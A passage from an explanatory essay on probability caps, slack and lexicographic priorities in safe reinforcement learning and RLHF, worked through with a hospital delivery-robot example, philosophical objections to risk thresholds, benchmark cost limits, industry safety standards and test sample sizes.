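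As in *Safe RLHF*, the limit applies to an average. Suppose the harm scores of 4,000 test responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 3. The upper bound on the mean is then about −0.44, so the model meets a limit of 0. Yet 43% of its responses score above 0, which the researchers treat as harmful. The same test could enforce a chance constraint if it scored harmful responses as 1 and all others as 0, then compared the upper bound with the permitted share of harmful responses.

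It is also unclear what a score of 0 means here. The cost model learns only from comparisons of two responses to the same prompt, without the additional labels *Safe RLHF* uses to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, but the model in the example would then fail. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, but the researchers warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

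### Checking each action for harm

A guardrail can apply a probability cap after training by checking each action before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that keeps many hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. It uses a cautious hypothesis that is still plausible to estimate the chance that an action causes harm, and it rejects the action if the estimate is too high.

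Suppose the delivery robot proposes to drive fast. Under one hypothesis, which has a probability of 95%, the chance of a collision is 0.0001. Under the other, which has a probability of 5%, it is 0.02, perhaps because the floor is wet. The average is about 0.0011, so a guardrail with a cap of 0.002 would allow the action if it used the average but reject it if it used the more cautious hypothesis.

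The guardrail also needs a rule for discarding implausible hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − α, the true hypothesis's probability never falls below α times its starting value, so a guardrail with a low enough cut-off is unlikely to discard it. But the true hypothesis has to be on the initial list, and the designer has to guess its starting probability. Bengio and colleagues (2025) later proposed using "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals, as such a guardrail.

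## What a probability cap does to trade-offs and repeated decisions

Capping the probability of a collision at 0.001 ends swamping for the delivery robot, which leaves its parking space and drives in Normal mode. But the cap may not keep safety first. The robot ignores differences in collision risk among options that stay below the cap, and a limit that looks strict for one trip can be loose for a year of trips.

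### Free risk below the cap

With δ = 0.01, the robot chooses Fast, which gains ten more units of delivery value per trip than Normal but collides 100 times as often. Over a million trips, Fast causes about 10,000 collisions and Normal about 100, but this difference doesn't affect the choice because both modes meet the cap. A mode with a collision probability of 0.0100001 would exceed the cap and be ruled out even if it delivered a billion units. Slack also makes differences in collision probability irrelevant among the options it keeps.

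*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a clinician who may ignore any risk of killing a patient that is below one in 500,000. One vaccine dose in 100 million is defective and lethal. Mixing in a certain chemical turns a dose pink and raises the risk of death 100-fold, to one in a million. That is still below the limit, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the clear dose. Barrington uses the case to object to theories that treat small risks as zero. It is an equally strong objection to a cap if the lower objective counts only the benefits of vaccination.

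One fix is to break ties by choosing the safer option. Smith suggests a similar rule in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replying to Lundgren and Stefánsson's objection that an agent that ignores a risk may choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. If two options tie when the agent ignores negligible risks, it compares them again with those risks included. Under such a rule, the clinician would choose the clear dose. The robot would still choose Fast, because Fast and Normal don't tie on deliveries.

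Under Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, the agent first discards the options that are too risky, then chooses among the rest by a weighted sum that still counts violations. Suppose the hospital sets δ = 0.01 and a penalty of 10,000 per collision. All four modes pass the filter, but Normal scores 99, Slow about 60 and Fast 10, so the robot chooses Normal. If the hospital tightened the cap to 0.001, the filter would remove Fast however much it delivered.

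Barrington's filter limits the expected severity of violations. Killing one person counts as −10 million and the limit is −1,000, so an agent may take at most a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so. A car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit somebody fails this filter even if it is no more likely to hit anyone than an ordinary car. A chance constraint on hitting somebody would treat the two cars alike.

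Filtered Maximization keeps the limit but also penalizes risk below it. The hospital therefore has to state how many deliveries would offset one collision, which a plain cap doesn't require.

### The price each cap implies

A hospital that sets only a cap has still put a price on collisions, and anyone can work it out from the deliveries it gives up. Suppose the robot may choose between modes at random. Loosening the cap slightly lets it move some trips from one mode to the next riskier one. If the modes have collision probabilities p₁ and p₂ and delivery values V₁ and V₂, the gain per additional collision is

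(V₂ − V₁) / (p₂ − p₁).

This is the Lagrange multiplier of the cap.

| Cap between | Modes in the mixture | Extra value | Extra risk | Deliveries per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 and 0.000002 | Park, Slow | 60 | 0.000001 | 60,000,000 |
| 0.000002 and 0.0001 | Slow, Normal | 40 | 0.000098 | about 408,000 |
| 0.0001 and 0.01 | Normal, Fast | 10 | 0.0099 | about 1,010 |

For caps above 0.01, the equivalent penalty is zero. If the robot must use a single mode, a cap can match a range of penalties. For example, a cap of 0.001 selects Normal, and so does any penalty between about 1,010 and 408,000.

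These implied weights, measured in delivery value per collision, might not match the hospital's own view of how bad a collision is. Raising the cap from 0.00009 to 0.00011 cuts the weight by a factor of about 400, although the hospital's view hasn't changed. The weight can also change when engineers add a mode. Suppose the new mode has a collision probability of 0.002 and a delivery value of 108. Under a cap of 0.001, the robot now mixes Normal with the new mode, and the weight rises from about 1,010 to 8 / 0.0019, or about 4,210.

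Equal caps can also waste deliveries when avoiding a collision sacrifices more delivery value in one place than in another. Suppose a second ward has the same modes and the same cap, but every delivery is worth ten times as much. Avoiding one collision there sacrifices about 10,100 units of delivery value, compared with 1,010 in the first ward. If the first ward had one collision fewer and the second had one more, the hospital would gain about 9,090 units with the same number of collisions overall. Equal caps prevent this exchange. The hospital may want that, since people in the second ward could reasonably object to facing more risk because their neighbours' medicines are valuable.

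### Does a finite price refute the priority?

A critic could argue that if every cap leads to the same choice as some finite penalty, the cap is just a weighted sum with an unstated weight.

Suppose deliveries become more valuable, so that a trip in Fast mode is worth 1,000 units. With a fixed penalty of 10,000 per collision, the robot switches from Normal to Fast on every trip. With a cap of 0.001, it can still use Fast on only one trip in eleven, or never if it must use a single mode. The implied penalty per collision rises to about 91,000, and it would keep rising with the value of the deliveries. The cap holds the risk fixed by letting this penalty vary, which a weighted sum can't do because its penalty is fixed. The priority is therefore real, since no single weight reproduces the cap's choices for every set of options.

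However, the cap gives priority only to keeping the risk at or below δ, which is a narrower aim than safety. Once the risk is within the cap, deliveries take priority over reducing it further. The priority also depends on how firmly the hospital is committed to δ. If the hospital would raise the cap for a valuable enough drug, it is willing to trade risk above δ for deliveries, at a rate it has not stated.

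Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* identifies a problem with any fixed limit that depends only on an option's own risk. If such a rule permits some risks and forbids others, it can't both give a verdict on every option and always favour the less wrongful of two equally good ones. If both options exceed the limit, the rule forbids both, even if one is far worse.

Two kinds of rule avoid this problem in Lee-Stronach's analysis. One is a strict lexicographic order, which leads to swamping, and the other is ordinary expected value with an upper bound on the lower objective. Barrington illustrates the bound with a violation valued at −10 million and other goods whose total value can never exceed 1,000. No amount of those goods can then justify an added risk of violation above one in 10,000, but smaller risks still count against an option. Like slack, the bound limits how much risk an agent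 adds but does not cap the total risk.

Lee-Stronach justifies the bound by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong. Barrington objects that the bound distorts choices among the lower goods. In Barrington's example, saving lives ranks below not killing, so the value of saving lives is bounded. A charity president will save 5 million lives just by getting to work, and can save one more by taking a car that costs a dollar extra to drive. The first 5 million lives bring the total value so close to the bound that the additional life counts for less than the dollar. A robot with a bound on its yearly delivery value would likewise give a medicine delivered in December less value than the same medicine delivered in January.

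### When a free sensor lowers the score

A cap can also make a choice depend on a risk that every option shares. In Barrington's example, the limit is 5%, and option A has a 2% chance of killing someone while option B has a 6% chance, so only A is permissible. Two percentage points of each risk come from the same event, which would be fatal whichever option the agent chose. If the agent learns that this event will not happen, A's risk falls to zero and B's to about 4.1%. Both options are then permissible, and the agent may switch to B if it is better in other ways. This violates the Independence axiom, under which the shared risk should make no difference. Barrington thinks someone who believes in absolute limits can accept this violation, since the shared risk helps determine whether the total exceeds the limit.

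Giving up Independence has a practical consequence for information. An agent that maximises expected utility never loses by receiving free information, because it can always ignore it. Chambers and Quiggin (2001), in *Information and the Risk-Averse Firm*, trace this result to Blackwell's work of 1951. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, produced a chance-constrained example in which it fails:

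0 > EVSI > EVPI.

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from seeing some data before deciding. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning the uncertain quantity exactly. In Blau's example, sample information is harmful and perfect information is more harmful.

The delivery robot example can show the same pattern. Suppose the corridors are crowded on 1% of trips, and in Normal or Slow the robot can collide only on those trips. The collision probability in a crowd is then 0.01 for Normal and 0.0002 for Slow. For Fast, it is above 0.001 with or without a crowd. The hospital caps the collision probability at δ = 0.001 and installs a free sensor, and the robot must meet the cap given the sensor's reading.

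| Sensor | Average delivery value | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Detects half of all crowds | 99.8 | 0.000051 |
| Detects every crowd | 99.6 | 0.000002 |

Whenever the sensor detects a crowd, Normal is ten times too risky, so the robot has to use Slow. With the perfect sensor, this happens on 1% of trips and loses 40 units each time, or 0.4 per trip on average. With the weaker sensor, the average loss is 0.2 per trip. The value of information, measured in deliveries, is therefore −0.4 for the perfect sensor and −0.2 for the weaker one.

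The cap is stricter with a sensor because Normal's risk has to be acceptable after each reading, not just on average over crowded and empty corridors. If the hospital applied the cap to the robot's whole plan before the reading, the robot could use Normal whatever the sensor showed and would lose nothing by having the sensor. An earlier article, *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming*, examined different interpretations of the probability in a chance constraint, and how earlier decisions and random outcomes affect the constraints on later periods.

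Blau's example started a long argument in the journal *Management Science*. Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* that Blau had only sketched his broader objections. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, widened the criticism by comparing chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner specifies the cost of correcting a shortfall after it occurs. They argued that a chance-constrained model and a recourse model can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent, and called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper answered in 1983, in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, that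 their critics had analysed a simple artificial example incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called that issue tangential and stood by their conclusions.

Jagannathan tried to connect the cap to an ordinary utility function in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985). In his formulation, information had its normal, nonnegative value. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that the utility problem was not equivalent to the original one, and that Blau's example therefore still stood. Jagannathan's *Response* offered a counterexample to a step in LaValle's argument. Nau used a numerical example in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* to show how hard it is to explain the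 value of information within chance-constrained programming.

In the robot's case, the negative values arise because the calculation counts deliveries and ignores collisions. The perfect sensor reduces delivery value by 0.4 units per trip and prevents 98 collisions per million trips, so the robot gives up about 4,080 units for each collision prevented. With a penalty of 10,000 per collision, the sensor raises the robot's score from 99 to 99.58. The critics are right that a cap gives the robot no credit for this additional safety. But the cap is still consistent, as long as the hospital specifies whether it applies before or after the reading.

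Both choices have drawbacks. If the cap applies after the reading, a manager judged on deliveries has a reason to unplug the sensor. If it applies before, the robot may drive in Normal mode into a corridor that the sensor shows is crowded. The loss also depends on what the sensor detects. A sensor that could predict every collision would let the robot use Fast on the 99% of trips when Fast was safe, raising the average delivery value to about 109.9.

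The same question of timing arises when the agent creates the uncertainty. In another of Barrington's cases, an agent points a gun at someone. The gun has 100 chambers, 99 of them loaded, and many other people may die if the agent doesn't pull the trigger. A 1% limit forbids pulling it. But the agent could toss seven coins and pull the trigger only if all seven land heads, which lowers the risk to about 0.8%. Barrington finds it hard to justify allowing this. Applying the limit again after the toss would prevent it, because even after seven heads, pulling the trigger carries a 99% risk.

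### Permissible acts that add up

A cap on the collision probability of each trip can allow a much higher probability of collision over many trips. A robot that makes 1,000 independent trips, each exactly at a cap of 0.001, has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

In 2006, Jackson and Smith used this kind of accumulation to argue against absolute moral prohibitions. In their example, as Huemer describes it, killing a skier would save several people, but nobody is sure whether the skier is endangering them on purpose. Suppose killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, and the limit on the risk of doing so is 5%. If two skiers each threaten a separate group, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, killing either one is permissible, but killing both is forbidden because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%.

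Huemer turns this into a general principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other, such as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. The skiers don't interfere with each other, yet a fixed limit violates the principle.

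A duty to produce something has the opposite problem. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who need $10,000 each. The donor ranks masterpieces above any relief of poverty, as long as the chance of producing one exceeds a threshold. If each artist's chance is just below the threshold, the donor should give each $10,000 to the poor when considering the gifts separately. But funding both artists raises the chance of at least one masterpiece above the threshold, so the donor should support both when considering the gifts together.

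One reply is that the acts aren't independent, because the limit covers everything the agent does. Once the agent has killed one skier, killing the other would take the total risk over the limit. Huemer answers with an example about criminal trials. Suppose the limit on the probability of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. A million convictions with about that risk would still make at least one wrongful conviction almost certain, so the limit would forbid even this cautious system.

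Whoever sets a cumulative limit also has to specify whose acts count. If a jury must include the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If jurors count only the risks they have taken themselves, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in the next case, while a new juror needs 95%. The hospital would have the same problem if it bought a second robot, because either the first robot would have to drive more cautiously or the total risk would rise.

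Another reply limits the risk to each person. A court system will almost certainly punish some innocent people, but each person's chance of being one of them is small. The hospital could cap each visitor's chance of being hit in the same way. Huemer shows that such a cap can forbid one action while permitting a worse one. With a limit of 10%, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. But he may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. A second limit on the expected number of victims would rule out the attack on the city.

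Lee-Stronach proves that the conflict arises for any fixed limit, including limits on average harm or its variance, if the theory must give the same verdict on a series of acts as on the individual acts. A defender could reply that only one level of description is correct, or that a series has moral properties the individual acts lack, but Lee-Stronach warns that such replies may look ad hoc.

Choosing a level of description, such as single trips or pairs of trips, is less of a problem for a machine. If the specification caps the risk of each trip, the cap does not apply to pairs, so no contradiction arises. The hospital still has to decide whether the accumulated risk is acceptable.

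It could also let the limit grow with the number of trips, for example by allowing one expected collision per 1,000. Any two trips that meet this rate separately also meet it together. The finite penalty that Huemer prefers adds up in the same way. But neither limits the chance of at least one collision, and over enough trips a collision becomes almost certain.

### Choosing a period

A joint cap over many trips does limit that chance, but the hospital has to choose how many trips the cap covers. The table gives the probability of at least one collision if the robot always uses the same mode and makes 100 trips a day.

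| Mode | One trip | 1,000 trips | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Slow | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Normal | 0.01% | 9.5% | 97.4% |
| Fast | 1% | 99.996% | almost 100% |

A 5% cap allows Fast if it applies to each trip, Normal if it applies to about 500 trips, and only Park if it applies to a year. If the hospital applied its per-trip cap of 0.001 to 1,000 trips together, Park would barely meet it and the robot would make almost no deliveries. Extending the period without raising the cap can therefore bring back the inactivity that the cap was meant to prevent.

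A joint cap can also encourage recklessness after a violation. It limits the probability of at least one collision during the period, so collisions after the first don't count toward it. If the robot has its first collision in March, the best plan under a yearly cap is to drive in Fast mode for the rest of the year. The hospital could prevent this by limiting the expected number of collisions instead, or by starting a new cap after each collision.

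### Caps that start again

Resetting the cap when the robot replans causes problems. Suppose the hospital allows at most an 11% chance of any collision over the next 1,000 trips. The robot can use Fast once and Normal 999 times, for a total risk of 10.4%. A second Fast trip would raise the total to 11.3%. The order of the trips doesn't affect their value, so the robot may as well take the Fast one first.

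If the robot replans after each trip, applying the same cap to the next 1,000 trips, it drives every trip in Fast mode while planning to use Normal from the following trip onwards. After 1,000 trips, the chance that it has had a collision is 99.996%, although every plan met the 11% cap.

To prevent this, the robot must keep the original end date and, as with slack over a whole run, carry its remaining allowance forward. If it completes a trip with collision probability p safely, the allowance for the remaining trips is

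δ′ = (δ − p) / (1 − p).

After one safe trip in Fast mode, this gives (0.11 − 0.01) / 0.99, or 10.1%. Another Fast trip followed by 998 in Normal would have a risk of 10.4%, so the robot must use Normal for all remaining trips.

Reapplying the cap can also be stricter than following the original plan. If the robot planned to use Normal throughout but applies its cap again when it sees a crowd, the cap may rule out Normal.

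Carrying the allowance forward keeps the robot consistent with its plan, but it makes the robot's behaviour depend on its history. One of two identical robots in the same corridor might have to drive more slowly because it had taken more risk earlier in the year. The people in the corridor would be in the position of Huemer's defendants, whose standard of proof depended on which juries their jurors had served on before.

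## How slack and violation levels are chosen

The delivery robot's caps and slacks so far are invented. A real hospital would need a reason to choose 0.001 over 0.01, since that choice determines whether the robot drives in Normal or Fast mode. Designers often take these numbers from the mathematics of the learning algorithm, from earlier papers or from tuning. They could also take them from safety standards in other industries, or calculate them from how much they would pay to avoid a violation.

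### Tolerances that suit the algorithm

The convergence proof of Skalse and colleagues needs a tolerance τ below the smallest gap between Q-values, which nobody knows in advance. Setting τ just below the smallest gap measured in a first training run goes wrong when two actions have equal true values, the case τ is meant for, because estimation noise can look like a real gap. For example, the robot's two equally risky loads had estimated collision probabilities that differed by 0.0000002. An engineer who mistook this difference for a real gap would set τ below it, and the robot would keep choosing between the loads based on noise.

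Skalse and colleagues expect the algorithm to behave well whenever τ is small, and their bound of τ/(1 − γ) on the lost value supports this. But whether a tolerance is small depends on the scale of the objective. A tolerance of 0.001 is negligible for a delivery score of 100, but for a collision probability it is ten times the risk of Normal mode, so the robot would choose Normal.

A tolerance set as a fraction of the best value adapts to the objective's scale. Jarne Ornia and colleagues, whose first objective is reward, mention 0.9 times the estimated best value as one possibility. Their constraint allows policies whose value is at least the best value minus the tolerance, so this setting lets the agent give up 90% of its performance on the first objective. Keeping 90% would require a tolerance of 0.1 times the best value.

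Proportional tolerances also depend on where the scale's zero is. Suppose the hospital allows a 5% loss. If the robot's safety score is minus its collision probability, 5% of Park's score is 0.00000005, and only Park passes. If the score is instead the probability of a trip without a collision, Park scores 0.999999 and 5% of that is about 0.05. All four modes then pass and the robot chooses Fast, even though both scores rank every policy in the same order.

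In the policy-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, the tolerance decays to zero, and the proof requires it to shrink faster than the policy's slowest learning rate. Suppose the tolerance at update t is 1/t and the policy adjusts as fast as the tolerance shrinks. The robot would use Fast for the first 100 updates, Normal until about update 10,100, Slow until update one million, and Park after that. An engineer who stopped training after 500,000 updates would in effect have chosen a slack of 0.000002 without considering how much risk was acceptable.

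Setting tolerances by hand also becomes tedious when there are many objectives. Tercan and Prabhu mention a heuristic that adjusts thresholds automatically in problems with several agents, where the number of thresholds grows rapidly. This saves work, but the algorithm's adjustments then determine how much each priority counts.

### The benchmark limit of 25

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, and used an expected-cost limit of 25 per episode in its experiments. Many later papers kept this limit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, so the limit allows violations in 2.5% of steps on average. Because the limit applies to an average, a robot could also meet it by avoiding every hazard in 39 episodes and spending the whole of the fortieth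 inside one.

A shared limit makes algorithms easier to compare, because a higher reward means little if one algorithm was given a limit twice as high. The number is a convention for comparing software in simulations, where nobody can be hurt, so it doesn't give a hospital an estimate of acceptable harm.

The convention is no longer universal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. It sets a limit of 5 for three locomotion tasks with speed limits, and limits of 20, 35 and 40 for the navigation tasks Goal, Push and Button. The paper scales the limits with task difficulty and describes this as standard practice.

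Scaling the cost limit with task difficulty suits a benchmark, since a limit that no algorithm can meet can't be used to compare them. It would be an odd safety policy. The robot in Button may incur twice as much cost as the robot in Goal because its task is harder, but that doesn't make a collision less harmful to the person hit. A hospital that set limits this way would allow more collisions in its crowded wards, and slack has much the same effect.

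The table compares these limits with settings from other work on constraints and ranked objectives.

| Source | Year | Quantity limited | Limit | Unit of exposure | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Expected safety cost | 5, 20, 35 or 40 | Episode | Difficulty of the task |
| Mestres and colleagues | 2026 | Probability of leaving the safe set | 10% humanoid, 5% drone | Ten-second episode | None given |
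| *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* | 2026 | Probability of too much power-line overload | 15% | Whole run | None in the main text |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* | 2025 | Average learned harm score | 0, with stricter limits down to −12 | Response | 0 is the limit in *Safe RLHF* |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Average learned cost | 0 | Response | Boundary between safe and unsafe labels |
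| Skalse and colleagues | 2022 | Loss of Q-value | Below the smallest gap between Q-values | Decision | Needed for the convergence proof |
| Jarne Ornia and colleagues | 2022 | Loss of expected reward | 0.9 times the best | Run | Offered as an example |
| Ray, Achiam and Amodei | 2019 | Expected safety cost | 25 | 1,000-step episode | A common limit for comparison |
| Wray and colleagues | 2015 | Extra journey time | 10 seconds | Trip | Room for routes the car can drive itself |

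Only Wray and colleagues' ten-second slack is based on something a user might want. The other values mostly serve to test an algorithm or to prove that it converges, so they are not recommendations.

The units also make the numbers hard to compare. An hour contains 360 ten-second episodes, so a humanoid that exactly met its 10% cap would leave the safe set in about 36 of them. A violation here is much milder than an accident, so this rate is less alarming than it sounds next to any industrial standard. The walking humanoid violates its limit when its base height drops below 0.67 metres. The drone violates its limit when it comes within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, and the episode ends only if it touches something. Interpreting a violation level therefore requires both the unit of exposure and a description of the event.

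### Picking a point on a curve

Whoever tunes the system tries many values of the tolerance or cap, plots performance against safety, and picks a point that looks good. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that with lexicographic learning, a designer doesn't have to define "reasonably well" in advance for each new task, but someone still has to choose the tolerance.

Suppose the hospital tries caps of 0.000002, 0.0001 and 0.01, and the robot delivers 60, 100 and 110 units per trip. The curve flattens after the second point, so the engineers choose 0.0001. They then fit a larger tray that raises Fast to 200 units. Now the curve is still climbing at 0.01, so the same method leads them to choose a cap a hundred times looser. The hospital is no more willing to accept collisions than before, but the engineers have loosened the cap to gain performance that it was supposed to constrain.

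A sweep can still show the hospital how many deliveries it would give up at each level of safety. The people accountable for collisions can then set the cap. They need to do this before the engineers start looking for the best-performing configuration, and they should keep the cap when the tray changes unless they have a separate reason to revise it.

Testing many configurations also raises the chance of accepting one that breaks the cap. Suppose an engineer tests 20 configurations that all break it, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To reduce this risk, the engineer can test the final choice on fresh data, or divide the permitted error for each test by 20 and run longer tests.

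High-confidence safe RLHF separates tuning from testing. During training, it multiplies two parts of the safety margin by 4 and 2, values that were found to balance safety and helpfulness well. The final test on held-out prompts uses neither multiplier, so a poor choice could reduce helpfulness or make the model fail the test, but it could not weaken the guarantee.

### Failure rates in other industries

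A designer could borrow figures published for several industries. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives one for large aeroplanes in its guidance on system safety. For machinery, ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions, such as emergency stops, from level a to level e. For cars, ISO 26262 sets targets for electronic hardware, with the strictest at level D. For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 suggests a figure for deaths.

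| Document | Event | Limit | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | One type of catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion | Flight hour, on average |
| ISO 13849-1, level e | Dangerous failure of a safety function | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million | Hour |
| ISO 26262, level D | Random hardware failure that violates a safety goal | Below 1 in 100 million | Hour of operation |
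| Regulation 2022/1426 | Death | 1 in 10 million, as an indication | Hour of operation |

EASA's guidance derives the aviation figure from past accident rates. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, which gave a total of one in ten million per hour. This total is divided equally among about 100 possible types of catastrophic failure, an assumed number described there as arbitrary, so each type is allowed a probability of one in a billion per hour. Planners use the same equal split, based on Boole's inequality, for joint chance constraints.

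Three of the four figures concern equipment failures, so they don't cover a learned policy driving into somebody while every component works. The figure for deaths is closer to what the hospital needs because it counts outcomes regardless of cause.

To use the borrowed standard, the hospital has to convert deaths per hour into collisions per trip. Suppose a trip takes six minutes and one collision in 1,000 is fatal. One death per 10 million hours is then one per 100 million trips, which allows one collision per 100,000 trips. With a cap of 0.00001, the robot chooses Slow. If one collision in 10,000 were fatal, the cap would be 0.0001 and the robot would choose Normal. The robot's choice therefore depends on an estimate of how often collisions are fatal, which the standard doesn't provide.

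### Working back from a price

A hospital could instead decide what it would pay to prevent a collision and set the cap accordingly. Governments already price risk this way. The US Department of Transportation valued each expected death prevented at $13.2 million in cost-benefit analyses with a base year of 2023.

If one collision in 1,000 is fatal, this comes to $13,200 per collision, leaving out injuries. If one unit of delivery value is worth a dollar, the hospital would choose Normal at any price between about $1,010 and $408,000 per collision, so it would set the cap at Normal's risk of 0.0001. The $13,200 figure could be 13 times too high or 30 times too low without changing the choice, so a rough estimate is enough.

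With the same assumption about severity, the death-rate standard selected Slow. Choosing Slow over Normal gives up 40 units per trip to prevent 98 collisions per million trips, or about $408 million per death prevented. The two methods differ by a factor of 30 without any arithmetic error, because the standard leaves out the cost of safety and the price leaves out whether the resulting risk would be acceptable to the people in the corridor.

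With a speed dial instead of four modes, the price would have to be more accurate. Suppose the best delivery value at a collision probability p is 10,000√p. The hospital should raise the cap until the extra deliveries per extra collision, 5,000/√δ, equal the price W, which gives

δ = (5,000 / W)².

Doubling the price divides the cap by four. For example, a price of 500,000 gives a cap of 0.0001, and a price of one million gives a cap of 0.000025.

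The cap leads to the same choice as the price only for the options the hospital had when it calculated the cap. If the hospital wants collision risk to stay fixed even when deliveries become more valuable, it has a reason to use the price once to set the cap and then keep it there.

### How many runs a cap requires

Whatever the reason for a cap, somebody has to check that the finished system meets it. The simplest test runs the system n times and passes it only if there are no violations. If the true violation probability were δ, the system would pass with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

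n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ),

which is roughly 3/δ when δ is small.

| Violation level | Runs needed without a violation | Time at 100 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Under a day |
| 1% | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 82 years |

Establishing the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Engineers therefore combine the measured failure rates of components. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A single neural network has no independent parts whose failure rates can be multiplied in this way, so a designer may be able to verify only a much looser cap than the one they want.

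A zero-violation test also rejects many good systems. Normal mode has a collision probability of 0.0001, a tenth of a 0.001 cap, yet it would complete 2,995 trips without a collision only 74% of the time. A test of about 4,740 trips that permits one collision gives the same 95% confidence, and Normal would pass it 92% of the time. The hospital has to choose the number of trips and permitted collisions in advance, because a tester who keeps adding trips after each collision until the result passes no longer has 95% confidence.

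The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand trips down one quiet corridor on one afternoon are weak evidence about a ward at visiting time. If a software update changes the policy, testing must start again. Testing in a simulator is faster, but the result holds only as far as the simulator is accurate, and a cap of one in a million requires it to be accurate about events its builders may never have seen.

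Researchers can run a language model many times with little effort. The largest experiment on high-confidence safe RLHF reserved 4,000 samples for its safety test. If people labelled every response and found none harmful, the researchers could conclude with 90% confidence that at most about 0.06% of responses to similar prompts are harmful. A service that answered a million such prompts a day could still produce nearly 600 harmful responses daily.

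### Margins for estimation error

Because test results vary by chance, designers must aim below the cap if they want a system to pass reliably. Suppose the hospital allows a collision probability of 0.001 and tests the robot on 10,000 trips. To be 95% confident that the robot meets the cap, the hospital can accept at most four collisions, although a robot exactly at the cap would average ten. A robot needs a true collision probability of about 0.00024 to have a 90% chance of passing, so its designers must aim for less than a quarter of the cap. With 100,000 trips, they could aim for about 0.0007. More testing therefore lets the robot use more of the permitted risk at the same level of confidence.

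General-purpose margins can be much larger. The model-free version in the work on Bellman certificates trains to a cap 2ρ below the real one. With a real cap of 0.001 and ρ = 0.00025, it would train to a cap of 0.0005 and then need about 118 million fresh runs to check the result at 95% confidence. The formula for the number of runs covers violation probabilities of any size and doesn't use the fact that rare events vary less.

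Mestres and colleagues also say how far a designer must tighten their constraint to be confident of meeting it exactly throughout training. Even if the estimates have no bias, the margin is at least

ε + ε² / (2αβ),

where ε is the sampling error and α and β are the constants in their update rule. For the humanoid, α is 0.00002 and β is 1. A sampling error of 0.01 then gives a margin of 2.51 unsafe steps per episode. The limit is only 0.1, so subtracting the margin would leave a negative number that no policy could meet. To bring the margin down to 0.01, the sampling error would have to be about 0.0006.

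Even the larger error would take far too many episodes to reach under their formula. The squatting policy's network has more than 160,000 parameters. If each entry of a sampled gradient can be as large as 1 and each update may fail with probability 0.0001, the formula requires about 74 billion episodes per update, whereas the researchers simulated 4,096 robots at a time. They acknowledge that the guarantee is loose compared with the safety their robots achieved. The evidence for the robots' safety therefore comes from the observed violation rates, and the theorem explains why the method is sensible to try.

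### When the cost is a learned model

All these margins depend on the system recognising a violation when one occurs. Many systems instead learn the cost from human judgments, and collecting more runs does not correct a wrong cost model.

The usual cost model comes from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. People see two runs and say which is safer. If the model gives them learned costs Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂, it predicts that people will call the first one safer with probability

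1 / (1 + e^(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂)).

Labels of safe and unsafe runs can also set the zero point, as in *Safe RLHF*. Li and colleagues point out that a model can learn the labels and the zero point perfectly and still get the constraint wrong, because a limit on expected cost depends on the size of the costs.

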